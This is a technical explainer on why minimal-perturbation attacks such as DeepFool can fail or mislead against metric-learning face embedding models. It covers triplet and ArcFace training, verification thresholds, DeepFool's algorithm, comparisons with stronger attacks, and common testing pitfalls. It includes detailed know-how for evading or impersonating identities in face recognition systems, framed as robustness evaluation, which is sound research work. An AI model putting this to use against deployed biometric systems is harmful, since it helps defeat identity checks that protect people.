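# Why minimal-perturbation attacks like DeepFool can fail against metric-learning embedding models

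## Embedding models and the decisions built on them

An embedding model is a neural network that turns an input, usually an image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two photographs whose embeddings are close together probably show the same person, or the same species of bird, depending on what the network learned to tell apart. Face verification, image search and phishing page detection all use such models. Like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that the system gives a wrong answer. DeepFool is an algorithm that produces such inputs by looking for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier switch labels. An embedding model outputs no label, so it is not obvious how to apply DeepFool to one, or what a tester should conclude if the attack fails. Both depend on how the network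 learned its embeddings and how the rest of the system uses them.

### Class scores and embeddings

A closed-set classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes known at training time. Its final layer computes one score, or logit, per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. It does this even when the input belongs to none of the classes, so a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 will classify a photograph of a cat as a digit.

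An embedding network outputs a vector, commonly of 128 or 512 numbers, and no single number stands for a class. A separate decision rule produces the answer by comparing the embedding of a new input, the probe, with the stored embedding of an enrolled identity, called a reference (or template in biometrics). The rule can be as simple as "same person if the distance is below 1.0". The set of all references is the gallery.

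The advantage of this arrangement is easy enrolment. Suppose an office door opens by face recognition and a new employee starts on Monday. A closed-set classifier would need another output and more training, with photographs of the new employee. An embedding system passes one photograph through the unchanged network and stores the resulting vector. When the employee leaves, the company deletes the vector. Recognition is called open-set when the people or objects met in use need not have appeared in training. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds this into its definitions by making the reference set distinct from the training set. FaceNet, the face model that Google researchers introduced in 2015, learned its embedding directly, with no class outputs at any stage.

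### Training with triplets

Metric learning means training a network so that inputs of the same identity land close together and inputs of different identities land far apart. FaceNet did this with the triplet loss, which scores three images at a time:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α)

Here a, the anchor, is an image of one person; p, the positive, is another image of the same person; and n, the negative, is an image of someone else. The function d gives the distance between the embeddings of two images, and α is the margin, a positive constant that the developer picks. The loss is zero when the negative is at least α further from the anchor than the positive is. Panum and colleagues use plain distances, as above, while FaceNet's version squares them.

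In a two-dimensional example with a margin of 0.5, the anchor is at (1, 0), the positive at (0.8, 0.6) and the negative at (0.6, 0.8). The distance from anchor to positive is √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63, and from anchor to negative √(0.4² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.89. The negative is further away by only 0.26, which is less than the margin, so the loss is 0.63 − 0.89 + 0.5 = 0.24 and training continues to update the network on this triplet. If the negative moves to (0, 1), its distance from the anchor grows to 1.41 and the same expression falls to −0.28. The loss is then zero, so this triplet no longer changes the network.

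The formula only compares distances with each other, so it doesn't set the largest distance at which a probe still counts as a match. Whoever deploys the model has to choose this acceptance threshold afterwards, usually by trying values on pairs of images with known identities.

### Training with class outputs that the system later drops

Training on triplets is hard to scale because the number of possible triplets grows combinatorially, as Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) point out in *ArcFace*. The larger of their training sets, with 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, allows more than two quadrillion triplets. They instead train a classifier over the training identities and keep only the part that produces the embedding.

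ArcFace gives each training identity a weight vector, scales that vector and the image's embedding to length one, and takes the cosine of the angle between them as the raw score. For the correct identity, it adds a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29°) to the angle before taking the cosine. It then multiplies all scores by 64 and feeds them to the usual softmax loss, which falls as the correct class's score rises relative to the others. An image at 60° to its own weight vector would score 64 × 0.5 = 32 without the margin. With it, the angle becomes almost 89° and the score drops to about 1.5. To raise the score again, the network has to move the embedding much closer to its weight vector, so embeddings of the same identity end up close together. CosFace subtracts its margin from the cosine instead, and the older SphereFace multiplies the angle. Deng and colleagues write all three as special cases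 of one formula.

The weight vectors and the class scores computed from them are used only for training. At test time, Deng and colleagues keep the embedding network without its last layer and use it to extract 512 numbers per face. They also remove from the training data anyone who appears in the test set.

One cannot tell from a model's name whether it was trained with a classification layer. Google released neither FaceNet's weights nor its training set, as Idiap's *Resnet V1 trained by David Sandberg* notes, and what most people download as "FaceNet" is David Sandberg's open implementation. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Face recognition using Tensorflow*, states that the pretrained models come from softmax training, not from triplets. A PyTorch port of the same weights, described in PyPI's *Face Recognition Using Pytorch*, returns a 512-number embedding by default. A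 single setting makes it return 8,631 or 10,575 class scores instead, depending on the training set. Those scores refer to people in an academic photo collection, and there is no reason to expect any of them in the gallery of the system under test.

### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

Most face models scale their embeddings to length one, so that every embedding lies on the surface of a sphere with radius one. Some developers then compare embeddings by Euclidean distance, the straight line between two points, and others by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors. On the unit sphere these carry the same information. For vectors u and v,

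d² = ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ

because both lengths are one and the product u·v is then the cosine itself. The anchor and positive above have a cosine of 0.8, which gives d² = 0.4 and d ≈ 0.63, as before. Identical embeddings are at distance 0, perpendicular ones at 1.41, opposite ones at 2. Both measures therefore rank any set of candidates in the same order, and every threshold in one has an exact equivalent in the other.

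The conversion works only for embeddings of unit length, and it is easy to apply to the wrong quantity. A threshold of 1.2 corresponds to an angle of about 74° if it is a Euclidean distance, 66° if it is a squared Euclidean distance, and 102° if it is a cosine distance (one minus the cosine). A tester who copies a threshold from other code without checking which one it is can end up attacking a system that accepts nearly everyone.

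### Four ways to use an embedding

Verification is the task of deciding whether a probe and one reference show the same identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. The system accepts the pair if the distance between their embeddings is within the acceptance threshold. A false match accepts two different people as one, and a false non-match rejects the right person. Raising the threshold produces more false matches and fewer false non-matches.

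In identification, the system decides which identity in the gallery, if any, a probe shows. A false positive matches the probe to the wrong enrolled identity or to any identity when the person is not enrolled, while a false negative misses someone who is enrolled. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022), a note from NIST, the US standards agency that tests face recognition software, reports that most algorithms run one comparison per reference. If each comparison has a false match rate FMR and the gallery holds N people, a probe triggers at least one false positive with probability 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. With one false match in a million comparisons and a gallery of 100,000, the probability is 9.5%. A threshold that is strict enough for unlocking a phone can therefore be too lax for searching a watch list. A significant minority of algorithms work differently, and NIST warns that the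 formula does not hold for them.

What counts as an error also depends on whether a person reviews the result. Grother, a NIST scientist, separates "lights out" identification, where the system acts on scores past a threshold without human review, from investigation, where a human reviewer examines a ranked list of candidates. An attack that moves the true match from first place to third may defeat the automatic system but leave the match on the reviewer's list.

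Retrieval uses no threshold. The system ranks stored items by their distance from the query and shows the nearest, as in a search for similar products, so even a query with no counterpart in the collection gets results. An error is a wrong item ranked first. The usual measure is Recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour belongs to the right class, and Panum and colleagues use it as their accuracy score.

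Clustering has no references either. The system groups unlabelled images whose embeddings lie close together, for example to sort a photo library by person. It errs when it splits one identity into several groups or puts two identities in the same group. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) points out that an attacker can alter only the probe when a system matches probes against stored references, because the references are already computed. In clustering, both images in every comparison are new inputs, so the attacker may be able to alter both.

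### An identity as a region

In verification, the system accepts any probe whose embedding lies within the acceptance threshold of the reference. On the unit sphere, these embeddings form a round cap centred on the reference, called the acceptance region. The decision rule defines a person's identity only by this region, so it accepts any image whose embedding falls inside, whether or not the image shows a face.

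*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) describes the general case, in which a decision rule maps each point of the embedding space either to an identity or to "unidentified". The decision region of an identity is the set of points that the rule maps to it. The paper observes that these regions do not, in general, partition the space. In a closed-set classifier, the class regions cover the whole space, so a point that leaves one class must enter another. An embedding that leaves its identity's decision region will often be classified as unidentified instead of as another identity.

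A match threshold can leave most of the embedding sphere assigned to no one. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed reference and a random direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.4, a random direction would have to be about nine standard deviations above the mean to match. The directions that match a reference form a cap around it, and even a million such caps leave almost the whole sphere empty. Real faces are not spread out at random, so this calculation describes the space more than the people in it. A rule that always picks the nearest reference, with no threshold, assigns every part of the sphere to someone. Under separate verification checks, two caps can overlap, so one probe can match two people.

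Leroy and colleagues also measured how tightly real identities cluster. Using five face models and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of about 13,000 photographs, they averaged the distances between embeddings of the same person and between embeddings of different people.

| Model | Distance measure | Average within an identity | Average between identities | Best verification accuracy |
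|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (Inception-ResNet-v1) | Euclidean | 0.670 | 1.376 | 98.51% |
| ArcFace (ResNet50) | cosine | 0.290 | 0.996 | 99.91% |
| ArcFace (ResNet18) | cosine | 0.327 | 0.994 | 99.74% |
| AdaFace (ResNet18) | cosine | 0.370 | 0.995 | 99.53% |
| SphereFaceR (iResNet100) | cosine | 0.276 | 0.993 | 99.83% |

In every row, the average distance between identities is at least twice the average distance within an identity. For the cosine models, the embeddings of different people are almost exactly at right angles. The FaceNet model here is Sandberg's version, which was trained with softmax, so its row is not evidence about triplet training.

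FaceNet's average same-person distance of 0.670 cannot be compared directly with ArcFace's 0.290 because the two models use different distance measures, so the figures do not show that FaceNet's identities are more than twice as spread out. If every same-person pair in FaceNet lay exactly at the average, the cosine distance would be half the square of 0.670, or 0.22. The pairs vary, and the average of squares exceeds the square of the average, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but the table does not show whether it is above or below ArcFace's 0.290. The averages also do not measure robustness, because they are computed from unaltered photographs and robustness depends on how far a small change to one photograph can move its embedding.

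### What an attacker wants, and how to measure the change

Evasion means making a probe fail to match its own identity, and impersonation means making it match a chosen other identity. In *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) call the first "obfuscation", while other writers call it "dodging". Kilany and Mahfouz use "evasion" more broadly, for any attack on a finished model, as opposed to poisoning, which corrupts the training data.

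Evasion moves an embedding out of one region, while impersonation moves it into another, and the distances differ. Suppose an operator runs the ArcFace ResNet50 model with an illustrative cosine-distance threshold of 0.6. A typical genuine probe is 0.29 from its reference, so it has to move at least 0.31 further away to evade. A typical stranger is at about 1.00, so it has to move 0.40 closer to impersonate. In a closed-set classifier, crossing a single boundary achieves both evasion and impersonation.

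White-box access means the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, the rates at which an output changes as each input value changes. People who test their own model have this access by default. For an embedding system, full access should also include the references, the distance measure and the threshold, because the system's decisions depend on them as well as on the network.

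The perturbation, δ, is the change to the image, and it has two standard measures of size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. For example, an ArcFace input of 112 × 112 pixels in three colours has 37,632 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 2/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.008 and an L2 norm of 1.52, and nobody would notice the change. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a larger L-infinity norm of 1 but a smaller L2 norm, also 1. Both norms measure the change to the input, while the distance between embeddings measures the change in the output, and a small change in either doesn't guarantee a small change in the other.

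An attacker can use these norms in two ways. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker limits the size of δ and does as much damage as possible within that limit. In a minimal-perturbation attack, the attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer. DeepFool is a minimal-perturbation attack, so it needs a definition of "changed answer" before it can take its first step.

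## How DeepFool works and what it needs from a model

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that gives a different class the highest score. There is a formula for this distance for a linear classifier, but not for a deep network. The attack therefore treats the network as linear around the current image, uses the formula to perturb the image, and repeats the process from the new image.

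### Two classes

Take a linear classifier with a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, that picks one class when f is positive and the other when f is negative. The points where f = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a straight line if the input has two values and a flat plane if it has three. The smallest change that reaches the hyperplane goes straight towards it, at a right angle:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. No shorter step reaches the decision boundary, because the score changes fastest along w, and movement perpendicular to w adds length without changing the score.

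A network's score is not linear, so DeepFool uses the gradient ∇f(x) at the current image in place of w. The step reaches the boundary of the linear approximation, which may not be the network's boundary. DeepFool therefore recomputes the score and gradient at each new image and keeps stepping until the sign of f changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding the root of an equation.

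Newton's method can approach a root without ever passing it. For example, let the input be a single number and f(x) = x² − 2, with the boundary at √2 ≈ 1.4142. Starting from x = 2, the steps lead to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, all slightly above the boundary, so the sign of f never changes. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1 + η, where η is a small overshoot, 0.02 in the original experiments. Here the total perturbation of −0.5858 becomes −0.5975, which moves the input to 1.4025, on the other side of the boundary.

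### More than two classes

With several classes, let f_k be the score of class k, and let o be the class that the model assigns to the original image. For every other class k, DeepFool computes the difference in scores and the difference in gradients at the current image:

g_k = f_k(x) − f_o(x)

w_k = ∇f_k(x) − ∇f_o(x)

The boundary between o and k is where g_k = 0, and its estimated distance is |g_k| / ‖w_k‖. DeepFool picks the class m with the smallest estimated distance and takes the step

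r = |g_m| w_m / ‖w_m‖²

DeepFool then repeats the calculation at the new image, so the nearest class can change between iterations. It stops as soon as the predicted label differs from the original label, o.

Suppose a model has two input values and three scores, f₁ = 2x₁, f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ and f₃ = 3x₂. At the input (1, 0) the scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the model predicts class 1.

| | Class 2 | Class 3 |
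|---|---|---|
| Score minus class 1's score | −1 | −2 |
| Gradient minus class 1's gradient | (−1, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Length of that gradient difference | √5 ≈ 2.236 | √13 ≈ 3.606 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.447 | 0.555 |

Class 2 is nearer, so the step is (1/5) × (−1, 2) = (−0.2, 0.4). It leads to (0.8, 0.4), where classes 1 and 2 tie at 1.6 and class 3 has 1.2. One step reaches the boundary because the scores are linear, but a tie does not yet change the label. With the overshoot, the perturbation becomes (−0.204, 0.408), and the label changes to class 2, which now scores 1.612 against 1.592 for class 1.

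The nearest boundary is not always the one with the runner-up class. If the third score were 6x₂, class 3 would still have the lowest score at (1, 0), but its boundary would be only 2/√40 ≈ 0.316 away, so DeepFool would move toward it. DeepFool's choice depends on both the gap between the scores and how fast that gap changes as the input moves.

DeepFool also works for other norms. To minimise the L-infinity norm, it divides |g_k| by the sum of the absolute values in w_k and changes every input value by the same magnitude. In the example, this gives the perturbation (−0.333, 0.333), which reaches the same boundary with a largest change of 0.333 instead of 0.4.

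*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepFool usually needs about three iterations, and that K iterations with C classes require 2CK passes through the network. Common implementations reduce the number of passes by considering only the ten highest-scoring classes by default.

### The results in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They compared it mainly with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and changes every pixel value by the same amount, ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's norm.

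| Network | Dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 100% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 39% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% |

DeepFool's perturbations were about 3.5 to 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, partly because that method used one value of ε per network. This was the smallest value that fooled 90% of the images, so many images received a larger change than they needed. The method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which is a poor way to keep the L2 norm small. In the L-infinity norm, DeepFool's advantage on MNIST and CIFAR-10 shrank to a factor of two or three.

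The DeepFool paper also compares its attack with an older one by Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of optimisation problems for each image. Against Network in Network, the perturbations were almost the same size (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the older attack took more than 50.

The researchers also retrained Network in Network on images generated by the fast gradient sign method and tracked its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign measurements overstated the improvement and did not show a loss of robustness after the first round of retraining. The fast gradient sign method is a weak attack, and DeepFool has since turned out to be fairly weak too, so its results can also mislead.

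### Attacks that find smaller perturbations

DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as greedy, since each step moves toward the boundary that appears nearest at that point. A successful run therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, which can be much smaller than the one DeepFool found. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented an attack whose perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 for DeepFool. Their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

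In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) examined why DeepFool's perturbations are too large. They gradually shrank its perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A minimal perturbation would stop working if it were shrunk at all, but the success rate of DeepFool's perturbations dropped sharply only at around 90% of full size. Their direction was also not optimal. The smallest perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so the cosine between it and the boundary's perpendicular should be 1. For DeepFool, the cosine was 0.89 on the small LeNet but only 0.14 on ResNet-18, a deeper network.

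SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes. It then corrects the total perturbation by computing the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point and keeping only the part that lies along this direction. If this moves the image back over the boundary, the algorithm repeats both stages.

Other attacks give up the geometry and search by gradient descent. DDN moves the image around on a sphere centred on the original, shrinks the sphere whenever the label is wrong and enlarges it otherwise. FMN extends the idea to other norms, while ALMA uses Lagrange multipliers to balance the size of the perturbation against misclassification. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks on ordinary networks, without adversarial training:

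| Attack | CIFAR-10: median L2 | CIFAR-10: gradients per image | ImageNet: median L2 | ImageNet: gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

DeepFool still needs the least computation, but it overestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of about three. The error was larger on an MNIST network with robust training, where DeepFool's median distance was 5.31, compared with 1.26 for ALMA.

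*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from a much wider comparison of 102 attack implementations. An attack scores 100% for optimality if, for every image, it matches the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. With the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, DDN scored 92.9%. DeepFool scored 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), both among the five worst scores. DeepFool's success rate also depended on the library. It changed the label on 98.6% of images in Foolbox but only 84.9% in ART.

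By 2026, serious comparisons no longer included DeepFool. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build combinations from a pool of seven minimal-perturbation attacks that includes neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool. For the L2 norm, their procedure selected ALMA, a related method called PDGD, and a minimal-perturbation version of APGD, which was originally a fixed-budget attack. This combination matched or beat AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for robustness benchmarks, on 12 of 13 defended models.

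These newer attacks, such as DDN and ALMA, are therefore better than DeepFool for estimating how far an image is from a class boundary. In their standard form, however, they still count a change in the highest-scoring class as success, just as DeepFool does.

### Carlini-Wagner and the confidence parameter

The Carlini-Wagner attack also stops at the boundary in its usual setting, although it gets there differently. It minimises the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a constant times

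max( max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ )

Here the Z_i are the logits, t is the class that the attacker wants and κ is the confidence parameter. The term is positive while another class has a higher logit than t, and it falls as the gap narrows. With κ = 0, it reaches its minimum of zero when t's logit equals the highest of the others. Increasing t's logit further would make the perturbation larger without reducing the term, so the best solution lies at the decision boundary. With κ = 5, the term keeps falling until t's logit is 5 higher than any other.

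Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 to find the smallest perturbations, and raised it to produce examples that would also fool a second network. With two MNIST models, the share of examples that fooled the second rose steadily until κ was about 20, where it was close to 100%. When the second model used a defence called defensive distillation, reaching that share took a κ of 40.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) also gives an untargeted form, in which any other class may win but has to beat the original class by κ. In the three-class example, κ = 0.5 raises the smallest sufficient change from 0.447 to 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67. With κ = 1, class 3 needs a smaller change than class 2 (0.83 versus 0.89), even though the boundary with class 2 is nearer.

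A small change can undo an adversarial example that barely crosses the boundary. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, use this as a defence by attacking the example a second time until its label changes again, which often restores the original label. Even saving the image can undo the attack, because an ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels. DeepFool's median perturbation of 0.31 on ImageNet, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, averages about a fifth of one grey level per value. Carlini and Wagner round their images to whole levels before they count a success, and repair any that the rounding has spoiled.

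### What DeepFool assumes

DeepFool's code runs on almost any network that outputs a list of numbers, but its result has the meaning given in the 2015 paper only if four conditions hold.

1. **The model has one differentiable score for each possible answer.** DeepFool works with differences between scores and between their gradients, so each score has to stand for an answer that the system can give. The gradients also have to be usable. In networks with defensive distillation, the final probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients round to zero, and DeepFool found no adversarial examples when Carlini and Wagner tried it. Their own attack, which uses the logits, succeeded on every image.

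2. **The highest score decides the answer.** Every boundary in the algorithm is a tie between two scores. If the system applies another rule afterwards, such as rejecting all inputs below a certain confidence, DeepFool's distances take no account of it.

3. **The starting label is correct.** DeepFool moves the image away from whatever class the model first assigned to it. If that class was already wrong, the attacker has nothing to do, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that moving the image to the nearest boundary might even correct the mistake. This is a practical concern: CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of its test images before any attack. Brau and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the smallest perturbation only for correctly classified inputs.

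4. **Any change of label counts as success.** *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepFool as an untargeted attack that stops as soon as the label differs from the original. The algorithm has no preference among the other classes and doesn't require the new one to lead by any particular amount.

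## When the attack targets outputs that the system never uses

DeepFool's code does not check whether the numbers it receives from a model are class scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) lists the algorithm's inputs as an image, a function that returns class probabilities, and a function that turns those probabilities into a label. An embedding network provides neither function, so the tester has to supply substitutes. Five mistakes at this step make the result worthless, though some of them produce a success rate close to 100%.

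### Embedding coordinates as class scores

The quickest way to run DeepFool on an embedding network is to pass in the network unchanged. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the label as the index of the largest output, so DeepFool treats a network with 512 outputs as a classifier with 512 classes. If coordinate 203 is the largest, the image belongs to "class 203", and DeepFool searches for the smallest change to the image that makes another coordinate larger. However, the method relies on each output being the score for an answer the system can give, which isn't true of embedding coordinates.

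DeepFool implementations do little to prevent this mistake. CleverHans, an attack library for TensorFlow, accepts a plain function as a model and treats its output as logits. It requires at least as many outputs as candidate classes, but an embedding with 512 coordinates easily meets that requirement. A PyTorch script on GitHub, *deepfool.py*, takes a network that outputs pre-softmax values, a description that also fits an embedding model.

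The documentation of Foolbox and of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes the ten outputs that DeepFool considers by default as the most likely classes, which is meaningless when the outputs are coordinates. ARES, a library from Tsinghua University, uses every output, so a 512-number embedding requires 512 gradient computations per step. Its published source code also has a bug that resets the smallest distance before the loop processes each class, so the step moves toward the last output in the list instead of the nearest boundary.

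| Implementation | Candidate classes by default | Overshoot | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 paper | all | 0.02 | none given |
| Foolbox | 10 largest outputs | 0.02 | 50 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 largest outputs | 0.000001 | 100 |
| CleverHans | 10 largest outputs | 0.02 | 50 |
| *deepfool.py* | 10 largest outputs | 0.02 | 50 |
| ARES | all | 0.02 | 50 |

The tester sees tiny perturbations and a very high success rate, but the system still matches the images to the right person. Suppose the two largest coordinates of the embedding are 0.134 and 0.121, typical values for a random unit vector of 512 numbers. Moving the embedding by 0.013/√2 ≈ 0.009 makes them equal. In the FaceNet model that Leroy and colleagues measured, two ordinary photographs of the same person are 0.67 apart on average, about seventy times that distance.

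Rotating the embedding space can confirm the cause. If we multiply every embedding, both the probe's and those in the gallery, by the same random rotation matrix, all distances stay the same, so the system makes the same decisions as before. But the largest coordinate, which DeepFool treats as the predicted label, will almost certainly be a different one. If DeepFool now starts from another label and finds another perturbation, its result depends on the choice of coordinate axes rather than on the system's decisions.

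### Class outputs left over from training

Some embedding networks, such as the PyTorch port of Sandberg's FaceNet, can still return scores for the classes they were trained on. DeepFool can attack these scores, and its result is a valid estimate of that classifier's robustness. But the deployed system doesn't use the classifier, whose classes are probably people outside the gallery. The predicted class can change from one of these people to another while the system still matches the face to the same person in the gallery.

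Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much attacking a class layer affects face verification. They put a 500-class layer on top of a face network and attacked it with the Carlini-Wagner method, which in its default form stops at the class boundary, as DeepFool does. For comparison, they attacked the embedding directly, pulling it towards the embedding of another person's photograph while changing no pixel value by more than 5 grey levels. They compared the altered images with ordinary photographs and accepted a pair if the cosine similarity was above 0.448. A targeted attack aims at one chosen person, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong one.

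| Attack | Impersonation: pairs accepted, before and after | Evasion: pairs rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Class layer, untargeted | 8.0% → 9.3% | 4.0% → 6.2% |
| Class layer, targeted | 50.5% → 34.9% | 4.0% → 17.1% |
| Embedding, untargeted | 19.9% → 81.5% | 4.1% → 9.9% |
| Embedding, targeted | 4.0% → 92.8% | 5.4% → 18.9% |

The attack in the first row is the closest to DeepFool, which is also untargeted. The attack on the class layer had almost no effect on verification, even though it was favoured by the 500 classes being the same people who appeared in the verification test. There is even less reason to expect an effect when the training identities come from an unrelated photo collection.

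The comparison has weaknesses. In the targeted class-layer attack, the system accepted half of the unaltered different-person pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the other rows, so the drop to 34.9% means little. Attacking the embedding also helped mostly with impersonation. For targeted evasion, both attacks raised the rejection rate by about 13 points, and the embedding attack did better only when Massoli and colleagues allowed it larger changes. The system then rejected 22.9% of pairs at 7 grey levels and 26.2% at 10. The two attacks also had different perturbation budgets, since the Carlini-Wagner method looks for the smallest change that works.

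You can confirm this cause by removing the classification layer and running the system again. If every decision stays the same, the attack targeted a part that the system doesn't use. A network trained only on triplets has no classification layer, so if a script gets class scores from such a network, somebody has added one. Unless they also trained it, its weights are random and it classifies photographs no better than chance.

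### Nearest-neighbour lookups and hard thresholds

A more careful tester might write a wrapper that returns the system's actual answer. For identification, it finds the reference nearest to the image's embedding and outputs 1 for that identity and 0 for all the others. For verification, it outputs 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The labels are now correct, but a gradient-based attack can't use the scores. A tiny change to the image moves the embedding slightly but usually doesn't change the decision, so the outputs stay at exactly 0 and 1. Their gradient is zero everywhere except at the decision boundaries, where it doesn't exist.

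If the lookup cuts the connection between image and output, PyTorch stops with an error, so the failure is easy to notice. If the wrapper uses a rounding or sign function, PyTorch keeps the connection but returns a gradient of zero. DeepFool divides by the length of the gradient difference, so in CleverHans and *deepfool.py* every boundary appears infinitely far away. No class counts as the nearest, and the step becomes infinity times zero, divided by zero. This fills the image with NaN ("not a number") values.

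The attack can even count such an image as a success. *deepfool.py* finds the new label with a NumPy function that returns the position of the first NaN if there is one, which here is position 0. Unless the image started in class 0, the code treats the label as changed and ends the loop.

Other attacks skip the image without a warning. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documentation describes one that "does not do anything if the model does not have a gradient". A tester who sees only the final success rate could mistake skipped images for robustness.

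You can test whether the lookup is responsible by adding a little random noise to the image and recording both the label and the distance to the nearest reference. If the distance changes but the label doesn't, the network is responding normally and the lookup is keeping that response from showing in the label.

A lookup does not by itself protect a system from attack. In another experiment, Massoli and colleagues attacked a system that assigned each face to the nearest of 500 average embeddings, one per person. They computed gradients from the distance between embeddings and used the lookup only to decide when to stop. With perturbations limited to 5 grey levels, 95.6% of the targeted attacks and 96.8% of the untargeted ones succeeded. DeepFool can also work on such a system if it uses scores based on distances.

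### The clean image as its own reference

An attack that works with distances needs a reference, and a tester may have only one photograph of each person. It is tempting to use that photograph as both probe and reference, and to push the probe away from where it started. Let x₀ be the clean image and f(x) the embedding of an image x. The squared distance is

D(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖² = Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀))²

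By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to pixel value j is

∂D/∂xⱼ = 2 Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀)) ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of all the derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, with one row per embedding coordinate and one column per pixel value. In matrix form, the gradient is

∇D(x) = 2Jᵀ(f(x) − f(x₀))

At the clean image, x = x₀, so the bracket is zero and so is the gradient. This is true of every network, however sensitive. A distance cannot be negative, so it is at its minimum at the clean image.

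Cosine distance has the same problem, because it is half of D for embeddings of unit length. Unsquared Euclidean distance has a sharp point at x₀ instead of a flat bottom, so it has no gradient there, and the code returns zero or NaN for the gradient depending on how it computes the square root.

An attack that follows the gradient of D therefore stays at x₀, where the gradient is zero, and returns the original image after 50 steps. DeepFool divides by the length of the gradient, so it again produces NaN values. A distance of exactly zero before the first step is a sign of this problem, since two different photographs practically never have identical embeddings.

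A small random change δ before the first step solves the problem for most attacks. Close to x₀, the difference f(x) − f(x₀) is approximately Jδ, so the gradient is approximately 2JᵀJδ, which is almost never zero. Take a network with two input values and f(x) = (2x₁, x₂), whose embedding is twice as sensitive to the first value as to the second. If δ = (0.01, 0.01), the gradient is (0.08, 0.02), so its first component is already four times its second. Each further step increases this ratio, and the attack eventually moves in the direction that changes the embedding most.

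A library's default settings therefore matter. In Foolbox, projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that takes many small steps, starts at a random point, while the almost identical basic iterative method starts at the clean image. If a tester adapts both to maximise the distance from the clean image, PGD works but the basic iterative method leaves the image unchanged.

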